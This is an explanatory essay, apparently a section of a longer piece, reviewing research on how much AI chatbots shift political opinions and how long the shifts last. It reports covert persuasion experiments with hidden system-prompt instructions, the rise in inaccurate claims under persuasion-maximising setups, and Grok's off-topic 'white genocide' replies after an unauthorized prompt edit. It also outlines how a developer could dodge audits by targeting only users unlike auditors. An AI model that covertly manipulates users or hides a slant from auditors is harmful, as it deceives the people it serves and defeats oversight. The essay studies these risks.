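Unlike a post in a feed, a chatbot can answer a person's objections within seconds. How much an organisation could shift public opinion this way depends on how much each conversation changes a person's opinion and how often such conversations happen. Many experiments have measured the effect of a conversation, but nearly all paid people to have the conversation.

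### How far one conversation moves a person

In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design to find out what makes an AI persuasive. They tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

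The instructions given to the models mattered more. When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as they could, opinion moved by 8.3 points. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Deep canvassing, in which human campaigners listen and build rapport, worked less well than just telling the models to be persuasive.

Extra training also helped, especially with freely available models. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign firm could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

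The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points. About 30 per cent of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average condition.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The models and the humans argued for the same ten British policies in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

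| Persuader | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14, depending on which experiments are pooled |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even the most persuasive individual, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

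The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

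Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were bad at spotting errors, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

This doesn't mean that lying is persuasive in itself. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, which made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors may just be a by-product of making many claims quickly. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody has varied the number of claims while holding length and speed constant.

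These results can be used to estimate a chatbot's influence in the averaging models. If an audience's average opinion is 50, a shift of 14 points covers 28 per cent of the distance to full agreement. In the anchored model with λ = 0.3, a source with 2 per cent of outside attention covers 1.4 per cent of that distance at each step. A chatbot would match that source by having one such conversation with each person every 20 steps, if later conversations worked as well as the first.

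Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the facts-and-evidence approach produced the fewest. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An organisation could therefore collect many signatures this way while barely changing public opinion.

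### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conversations whose topics people chose themselves. They built a general-purpose chatbot using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 participants entered the experiment, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

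- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 1,106 used the chatbot without these instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used it without the instructions, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation. The chatbot's hidden instructions were to wait for such an opening and make its case in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation.

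| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in average position, on a scale of 0 to 100 | about 1 point | 12 points |
| Shift in the share supporting $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words on basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 12-point shift from the open conversation is close to the 13 to 14 points in the British experiments. The 21-point figure is larger because it counts people who moved from opposition or neutrality to support, or the reverse, and a modest change in opinion is enough for that.

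The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.069 standard deviations. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no clear sign that one was building up.

Forty per cent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see it, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, this had nearly doubled the share of the covert group who had seen a mention. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations.

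The models themselves could change people's opinions. In a separate experiment with paid participants, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Exposure multiplied by effect

A campaign's average effect on a population is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on those people. In the covert group, the hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues estimate that these arguments moved the people they reached by 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives the overall effect for the group, about 0.034 standard deviations.

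If the people reached had moved as far as those in the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. Limited exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the arguments cut it by a further factor of five. In these data, the weakness of the arguments mattered more than the rarity of persuasive conversations, which Velez and colleagues stress.

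The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for these asides had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions shifted no further. People who encountered basic income saw it mentioned in nearly four conversations on average. They may have read almost as many words about it as people did in the open conversation, but in scattered remarks while they were trying to do something else. Part of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey.

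Exposure would probably be a bigger obstacle outside the experiment. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and a chatbot has unusually many natural openings to bring up basic income. Everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5 per cent of conversations on their platform, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

An outside campaign has to pay to attract people to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared this cost with that of ordinary advertising. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. In one experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The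 researchers used the 5-point figure to calculate the cost per additional supporter.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect per contact | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Meta advert inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Recruitment through Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

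At $3.68 a conversation, for example, a 5 per cent chance of persuading someone costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter.

The chatbots look cheaper than adverts only because Chen and colleagues assumed that an advert keeps just 1 per cent of its experimental effect in the real world, where viewers may pay little attention, but that a chatbot keeps all of it. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advert's effect would survive, and 1 per cent was the lowest answer. The median was 14 per cent, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Adverts become cheaper than all three chatbot methods once they keep slightly more than 2 per cent of their experimental effect.

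Estimates of chatbots' effects need a smaller discount than those for adverts, since people can't have a conversation without taking part. Some discount is still reasonable, because Chen and colleagues found that their Prolific participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta did. However, their chatbots were weak by later standards. They followed instructions based partly on canvassers' training materials and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, about as many as the AI in the 2026 British experiments wrote in one message. A chatbot with a larger lasting effect would lower the cost per voter proportionately.

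Few people accept an invitation to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04 per cent of the people who saw it. Recruiting Prolific's entire American membership, about 110,000 people, would produce 5,500 votes.

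### When the developer is the campaigner

The developer of a popular chatbot can reach its existing users without advertising. It can change what the chatbot says to all of them by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that some replies attributed this to instructions from the company. A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but xAI later confirmed that someone had changed Grok's prompt.

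The Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial ...* (2025) reports that the company said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" instructing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Musk had strong opinions on the topic. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) says he had accused South Africa of a "genocide of white farmers", and that President Trump was admitting white South Africans as refugees at the time. None of this establishes that Musk knew about the change.

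According to the company, a single employee's edit caused this. The replies were so crude that users noticed almost at once, and the replies stopped within hours. Nobody measured whether they changed any opinions, but an irrelevant lecture in answer to a question about baseball seems unlikely to persuade many people.

A subtler attempt than Grok's would be harder to catch. In the basic income experiment, users of the covert chatbot rated it only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than the control group did, and 0.12 points higher for bias. The researchers could detect these differences by comparing averages across about 2,000 people, but an individual user can't make that comparison. Attempts that nobody notices also don't become public, so Grok's blunder is a poor guide to how often developers try this or how well they hide it.

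Publishing system prompts makes hidden instructions harder to use. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, change how it reviewed edits to them and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, according to Space Daily. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) shows that by November 2025, xAI and Anthropic were publishing prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were not.

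But outsiders have to trust that the published prompts are complete. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI blamed a prompt that told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison found that this instruction did not appear in the company's published history of its prompts. Publishing prompts also doesn't reveal a slant that the developer has trained into the model.

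Independent auditors can avoid this problem by asking the chatbot the same questions every week and looking for changes in its answers. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits because covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies. A developer could make covert persuasion harder to detect by targeting only users who don't resemble auditors with new accounts, such as those in one state or those with long histories on the service.

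### What users do about bias

A developer that pushes a political line also risks losing customers. In the basic income experiment, people in the covert group were slightly less willing than the control group to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. They were earning $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether paying customers would leave. A chatbot that argued openly would probably lose more goodwill, since participants rated the open conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about an unrelated topic.

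People who believe a chatbot is against their side are also harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of one of these beliefs in three rounds of messages. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians.

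The message reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, and the share of people who completely abandoned their original belief fell from 34 to 22 per cent. Participants who had seen it wrote more and argued back more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect. Knowing that the persuader is an AI doesn't seem to help either, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI.

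A loss of 28 per cent would still leave about 10 of the 14 points that a conversation produced in the British experiments. The accusation can also work when it is unfair. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful in this experiment, and the accusation still made people less willing to give up a mistaken belief. A politician could use the same tactic against an honest chatbot that contradicted them.

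Exposing a developer's campaign could reduce its effect by more than the 28 per cent, because some people might also stop using the chatbot. If a third of users left and the rest became 28 per cent harder to persuade, the campaign's overall effect would fall by about half. Users who liked the chatbot's politics would have less reason to leave, but they also have the least room to move in its direction.

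### How much a determined developer could do

The covert experiment may underestimate what a developer could achieve. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be brief and restrained, and they changed only its instructions, whereas a developer could also train the model to be more persuasive. A developer would also know its users better, although the *Levers* results suggest that personal information adds little in a single conversation. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand and knew they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more cautious than ordinary users.

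The researchers also made persuasion easier than it would normally be by paying people to keep talking, adding prompts about economics and choosing an issue on which few Americans had made up their minds. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues and in prominent elections.

Even a small effect could matter if one company had enough users. Suppose 40 per cent of voters used the same chatbot, and it moved 1 per cent of those users from one candidate to the other. The second candidate's share of the vote would rise by 0.4 percentage points and their margin over the first by 0.8, enough to decide a very close race. But the experiment is too imprecise to show whether such a shift is realistic. It estimated a 1-point shift in the intended direction, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

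A developer might do better to wait until people ask about politics and then slant the answer. The reply could be as long as needed, and a political argument would not look out of place. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Someone having ten typical conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Requests for advice on how to vote were much rarer, at 0.01 per cent. The people who ask are also likely to be unusually interested in politics, and such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

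Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75 per cent of conversations, or more than one every two weeks for the same user. A general slant to the left or right would therefore have many more chances to influence people than a campaign on one issue or election. Auditors would also have more chances to find it, because it would affect answers on many subjects.

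## How long an induced change of opinion lasts

A company that slanted its chatbot just before an election would need the effect to last only until people voted. A government that wanted to change a country's view of a war would need the effect to last for years, or would have to keep the campaign running. How hard it is to make a change last varies between models, because they differ in what moves people back toward their earlier opinions once the source stops trying to influence them.

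### What the models predict

In the DeGroot model, a one-time change in one person's opinion can permanently shift the group's. In the line of three people, raising B's opinion by 0.2 raises the consensus the group settles on by 0.1, because B holds half the influence.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Maximising the Influence of Temporary Participants in Opinion Formation*, worked out how such pushes add up for an advertiser that appears only a limited number of times. Suppose the people it reaches hold a combined share c of the group's influence and give the advert a share ε of their attention, and the group settles between appearances. After k appearances, a population that started at 0 stays permanently at

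1 − (1 − cε)^k

With c = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 20 appearances, the result is 0.095. The formula depends on the audience's influence rather than its size, so a few influential viewers can have as much effect as a large crowd.

Under anchored averaging, the shift fades. If everyone has the same anchoring λ and receives as much attention as they give, a fraction 1−λ of the average shift remains after each step. At λ = 0.3, 70 per cent of the shift remains after one step and 3 per cent after ten. At λ = 0.05, the shift halves in about 14 steps.

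The anchor can also move. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that it need not be a person's first opinion, and that the media may set it. In a version by Out and colleagues, the opinions people settle on become their new anchors, and the whole shift lasts. A milder assumption is that each person's anchor moves 5 per cent of the way towards their current opinion at every step. At λ = 0.3, a brief push to everyone's current opinion then fades quickly at first, but 0.05/(0.05 + 0.3), or 14 per cent, of it remains permanently.

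| Share of a population-wide shift left after | 1 step | 10 steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 0.05, fixed anchor | 95% | 60% | 0 |
| λ = 0.3, fixed anchor | 70% | 3% | 0 |
| λ = 0.3, anchor moves 5% per step | 70% | 15% | 14% |

Very weak anchoring is easy to mistake for no anchoring. In a four-person example from *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (2018), opinions first approach 0.22, the consensus that DeGroot averaging would produce, and only later drift to their final values near 0.30. If λ were 0.01 in the line of three, the push to B would spread through the group within a few steps and then take about 69 steps to halve. A researcher who stopped after ten steps might conclude that the change was permanent.

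In the models where people switch sides, an induced change lasts on average if people simply copy each other's opinions. If people switch only after two contacts disagree with them, the change lasts only if converts have become the majority. To reverse a completed change, opponents would need a committed minority of their own, above the same 17.2 per cent threshold.

The percentages in the table describe a shift across the whole population, whereas an experiment persuades a few people whose friends have heard nothing. Even without anchoring, someone who gives their own view half the weight then loses about half of the shift at each step, because their friends draw them back. The shift doesn't vanish, because they also move their friends slightly, but a survey of the persuaded person would show only the loss. Fading in an experiment therefore doesn't prove anchoring, and the effect of a campaign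 that moved everyone at once might last longer than the experiments suggest.

### What follow-up surveys find

Most persuasion experiments end within minutes of the conversation, but a few teams surveyed their participants again later. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed British adults again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained, depending on which of two conversations they measured.

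The longest follow-up is from the study comparing AI with canvassers, debaters and other human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not detectable and was 1.5 points smaller than AI's.

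AI's effect kept 14 per cent of its initial size, compared with 5 per cent for the human effect. The human figure is too imprecise to show that the effect of conversations with people fades faster. The researchers had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, since its long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 per cent of the bonus, and professional canvassers by 7 per cent. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and chose again, neither effect was detectable.

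Velez and colleagues tracked a smaller effect more closely. Before their basic income experiment, they gave the same chatbot one of two hidden instructions for about a week. When users brought up social media, it either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced view. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were active. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later, 0.06 to 0.08 in the surveys five to eight weeks later, and an undetectable 0.03 after nine weeks.

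The change in one specific belief seemed to last longer than the change in general attitude. Eight weeks on, users of the slanted chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.105 standard deviations, down from 0.187 at first. That is 56 per cent of the original effect, compared with 35 per cent for the five questions combined. But the estimates are noisy, and the researchers had not preregistered this test.

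| Persuasion | First effect | Later effect | Time between | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted chatbot, social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 3 weeks | 58% |
| GPT-4o, British policies | not comparable | not comparable | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbot, US immigration policy | 13 points | 5 points | 5 weeks | about 38% |
| Slanted chatbot, social media | 0.17 SD | 0.06 SD | 8 weeks | 35% |
| AI, British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | about 10 months | 14% |
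| Human persuaders, British policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | about 10 months | 5% |

The immigration figures are from the experiment by Chen and colleagues that compared chatbots with campaign videos.

Results on other subjects are less consistent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans immediately afterwards, but most of that gain disappeared within a week. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by contrast, the gap between a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one was 0.107 on the study's index at first and 0.128 two weeks later. With only about 50 participants and two outliers removed, this is weak evidence that the effect grew, and not very strong evidence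 that it lasted.

### Why one half-life does not fit

If AI's effect on the British participants had faded at a constant rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, its half-life would have been about 3.6 months. After one month, 83 per cent of the effect would have remained, about twice the share the *Levers* study found. Sampling error in the ten-month figure can't explain the difference, because even if the true effect at ten months were 0.4 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, a constant rate would leave 71 per cent after one month.

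The calculation also fails in the other direction, because an effect that lost 61 per cent of its size every month would shrink from 12.9 points to about 0.001 points in ten months.

A curve with two parts fits better, with 14 per cent of the effect permanent, or nearly so, and the rest halving every 17 days. It matches the results at one month (39 per cent remaining) and ten months (14 per cent) because it was fitted to them. It also gives 35 per cent at five weeks, where Chen and colleagues found about 38, and 51 per cent at three weeks, compared with 58 in the social media test.

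This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the studies used different AI models, and the *Levers* conversations were shorter and covered hundreds of issues, not just ten that debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. A constant half-life of about four weeks fits the social media test well on its own, so the case against a constant rate rests mainly on comparing results at one month with results at ten months.

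A fast loss followed by a slow one could come from a moving anchor, or from a mixture of people, some of whom soon return to their old view while others keep the new one. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, in which case part of the immediate shift was never a change of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still present after months is hard to explain this way. Their argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared.

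### Adverts, canvassers and op-eds

Long before chatbots, research on campaigning found that persuasion fades quickly. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) studied about $2 million of advertising for the incumbent, Rick Perry, in the 2006 race for governor of Texas. The researchers randomly chose when television adverts began in each of 18 media markets and how many ran, and polled voters daily. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the adverts ran, but one week's adverts changed the next week's opinion by −0.17 points, effectively zero.

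Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, compared the adverts shown in different areas before the 2000 US presidential election with about 12,000 interviews from the same weeks. They estimated that an advert's effect halved in about four days in the presidential race, and in one or two days in the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the presidential effect remained after six weeks.

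The estimated half-life depends heavily on the assumed curve. For the presidential race, a constant rate of loss gave a half-life of 11 days, while a curve that falls steeply and then flattens gave two days from the same data. The steep curves fitted slightly better.

Hill and colleagues attribute the shape of the decay to two ways of forming an opinion. Most people answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind, which may be an advert they saw the night before. A smaller number weigh the advert when they hear it and adjust a lasting judgement, which can survive after they forget the advert. In the model, this lasting judgement acts as a slowly moving anchor.

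A fading effect can still change an election if people vote before it disappears, because a vote still counts after the opinion behind it has faded. Hill and colleagues found in county voting records from 2000 that one viewing of an advert on the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of one viewing in the preceding six weeks.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and adverts. Contact more than two months before a general election moved voters by an average of about 2 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, although this estimate is imprecise. In studies that measured again nearer the election, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The average effect of contact during the last two months was also indistinguishable from zero.

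In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 6 points, but this effect, too, was gone by election day. When the same organisation canvassed again in the final weeks, it had no detectable effect on that race, even immediately afterwards.

Kalla and Broockman argue that as an election approaches, voters hear both sides and fall back on party loyalty. In the anchored model, this would mean λ rises during the campaign. Contact close to the vote did persuade voters when they couldn't rely on party labels, as in primaries and votes on ballot measures. Before a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassing raised support by 11 points. About a month later the estimate was still 9 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

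The effects of policy arguments can also last longer than those of candidate adverts. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that reading a single opinion article moved people's views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. A conversation with a chatbot about a policy is more like reading such an article than watching a 30-second advert, and people may rely less on party loyalty when judging a policy than when judging a candidate.

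### Repeated contact

An organisation could make up for fading by coming back. If each contact adds d points and a share r of the existing shift survives until the next contact, the shift immediately after a contact eventually settles at

d / (1 − r)

For one conversation a month with d = 12.9 and r = 0.39, this gives a shift of 21 points after each conversation, falling to about 8 before the next. If the effect of adverts disappears within a week, r is close to zero in a weekly campaign, so the shift stays at about what one week's adverts produce, however long the campaign runs.

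The formula assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. Under the two-part curve, 79 per cent of the effect remains after a week, so weekly conversations would add up to a change of 61 points. Someone who started at 50 on a 100-point scale can move only 50 points. If each conversation instead closed 26 per cent of the remaining distance to full agreement, the total change would level off at 31 points. Even that is probably too high, because later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard, and the people who are easiest to persuade would already have changed their minds.

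The formula also requires r to be constant, but the long follow-up contradicts this. If every conversation left 1.9 points permanently, 12 conversations would leave about 23 points, and the total would keep growing with each further conversation. Nobody has tested whether the effects of full-length conversations add up in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues name it as a question for future research.

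The eight-week basic income experiment tested a much weaker form of repetition, and its weekly surveys showed no build-up of the effect. The chatbot argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 conversations per person, so most people had little repeated exposure. The effects may also have faded before they could add up. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one within seven days, and 0.034 overall. These groups differ in how they used the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it is consistent with a passing remark losing most of its effect within days.

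Steady repetition can maintain an effect even if it doesn't increase it much. Hill and colleagues estimate that a presidential candidate who ran twice as many adverts as the opponent for six weeks would gain 2.9 points by election day. About half of this gain would come from the final week, and the rest from what remained of the effect of the previous five.

### Opinions that fade and habits that stay

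A change of opinion can also last because the campaign has altered what people see afterwards. On X, some users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative accounts, and would keep seeing those accounts' posts after switching back. Their opinions could therefore stay changed even if each post's effect faded within days.

In the anchored model with λ = 0.3, a source that gets 2 per cent of outside attention raises opinion in an evenly balanced population by 2.2 points. If the source disappears, only 0.06 points of the rise remain after ten steps. If everyone has started following the source, the full rise lasts as long as they keep giving it the same attention.

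A survey six months later would find a lasting change of opinion in the second case, although nobody holds the new opinion any more firmly than in the first. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by having a random half of the participants unfollow the new accounts and measuring everyone's opinions again some weeks later. A single conversation with a research chatbot leaves behind nothing comparable to a follow list, so the 1.9 points left after ten months more likely reflect a change in what people remember or believe. A campaign may benefit more from gaining a follower than from changing someone's belief, because it can reach a follower again without paying for another introduction.

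## How well the models match real people

The same source can move a population by 14 points or by 2, depending on how strongly people are anchored to their original opinions. To choose between such predictions, researchers have to estimate the model's parameters from data (calibration) and then test its predictions against other data (validation). Starnini and colleagues write that data on opinions are sparse compared with the many models, and that researchers reviewing the field have pointed this out for more than a decade.

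### Why the models are hard to test

Time in the models is measured in steps, which don't correspond to a fixed number of days. This makes it hard to infer from polls why opinion moved. A 14-point shift can come from a weakly anchored population that gives a source little attention or from a strongly anchored one that gives it much more. If the first population updates its opinions once a day and the second about once a week, daily polls would show almost the same curve for both. Even a perfect record of opinion couldn't distinguish them without evidence about attention or how often people reconsider.

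Modellers also have to decide whether people update their opinions simultaneously or one at a time. If two people each fully adopt the other's opinion, they keep swapping opinions when they update simultaneously, but agree after the first update when they take turns.

Influence weights are just as hard to observe. A platform can record that B saw A's post, but not how much the post influenced B. Starnini and colleagues describe methods that estimate the weights most likely to have produced a given history of opinions. These methods assume that the chosen model generated the data, so they return best-fitting weights even if people follow some other rule.

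People also choose friends who resemble them. If supporters and opponents of a tax each choose 80 per cent of their friends from their own side, a survey will find that friends tend to agree, even if nobody has changed anyone's mind. Following the same people over time helps, but two friends who read the same newspaper may both change their views in the same week without influencing each other. The surest way to separate influence from resemblance is to randomly vary what people hear.

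Very different rules can also fit the same data. According to Starnini and colleagues, the voter model reproduces the spread of vote shares across US counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. A model that combines contagion between people with an outside influence explains similar data. The plain voter model contains no campaign, so a good fit to election results is weak evidence of how much campaigns matter.

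### Experiments on people

*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) tested anchored averaging on 30 groups of four people. Each group discussed 15 issues in sequence. Participants recorded an opinion privately before each discussion and another afterwards, then divided 100 chips among the group, including themselves, according to each person's influence on them, as in the earlier experiments by Friedkin and Johnsen. Final opinions closely followed the model's predictions. This is good evidence that people in small groups average each other's opinions but also hold on to their first ones. But participants divided the chips after the discussion, so they may have inferred who influenced them from how far they had moved. The test also used the chips people kept for themselves to measure λ, so it did not measure anchoring independently.

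Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested averaging in larger networks. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. People made a first guess alone, then revised it twice after seeing their contacts' average guess. The DeGroot model predicts that the group's average will not change if everyone has the same number of contacts and gives their own view the same weight. In the experiment, the average became more accurate because people with more accurate first guesses revised them less.

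The DeGroot model can explain this if some people give their own view more weight than others do. In a network of equal, mutual ties, a person's influence is proportional to 1/(1−s), where s is the weight they give their own view. Someone with s = 0.8 therefore has four times the influence of someone with s = 0.2. This helps the group when the people who hold most firmly to their views are the best informed, but a paid advocate holds firm regardless of the facts. In other groups, everyone could see one central person's guess, and the average guess moved towards it whether or not it was right.

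People may also learn as Bayesians, working out how much new information each message contains instead of averaging the messages. A Bayesian recognises when a neighbour is only repeating what others have said, while an averager counts the repetition as new evidence and follows the majority. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, compared the two models using networks of seven people. Each person received a private hint about which of two possibilities was true, and the hint was right five times out of seven. Everyone then guessed repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' previous guesses each time. The researchers estimated that about 10 per cent of the 665 Indian villagers and 50 per cent of the 350 Mexican students were Bayesian.

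The difference matters for fake accounts because an averager treats five copies of one message as five opinions. It also offers another explanation for lasting disagreement. In a circle of four friends who all know one another and have one outside contact each, the friends will outvote their outside contacts forever if all four start with the wrong hint. With hints of this quality, that would happen in about one in 150 such circles, even without anchoring.

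In models where people switch sides, zealots on one side can create a tipping point only if a person's chance of switching equals the share of their contacts who disagree with them, raised to a power above 1. When a tenth of their contacts disagree, the chance of switching is 32 per cent at a power of 0.5, 10 per cent at 1 and 1 per cent at 2.

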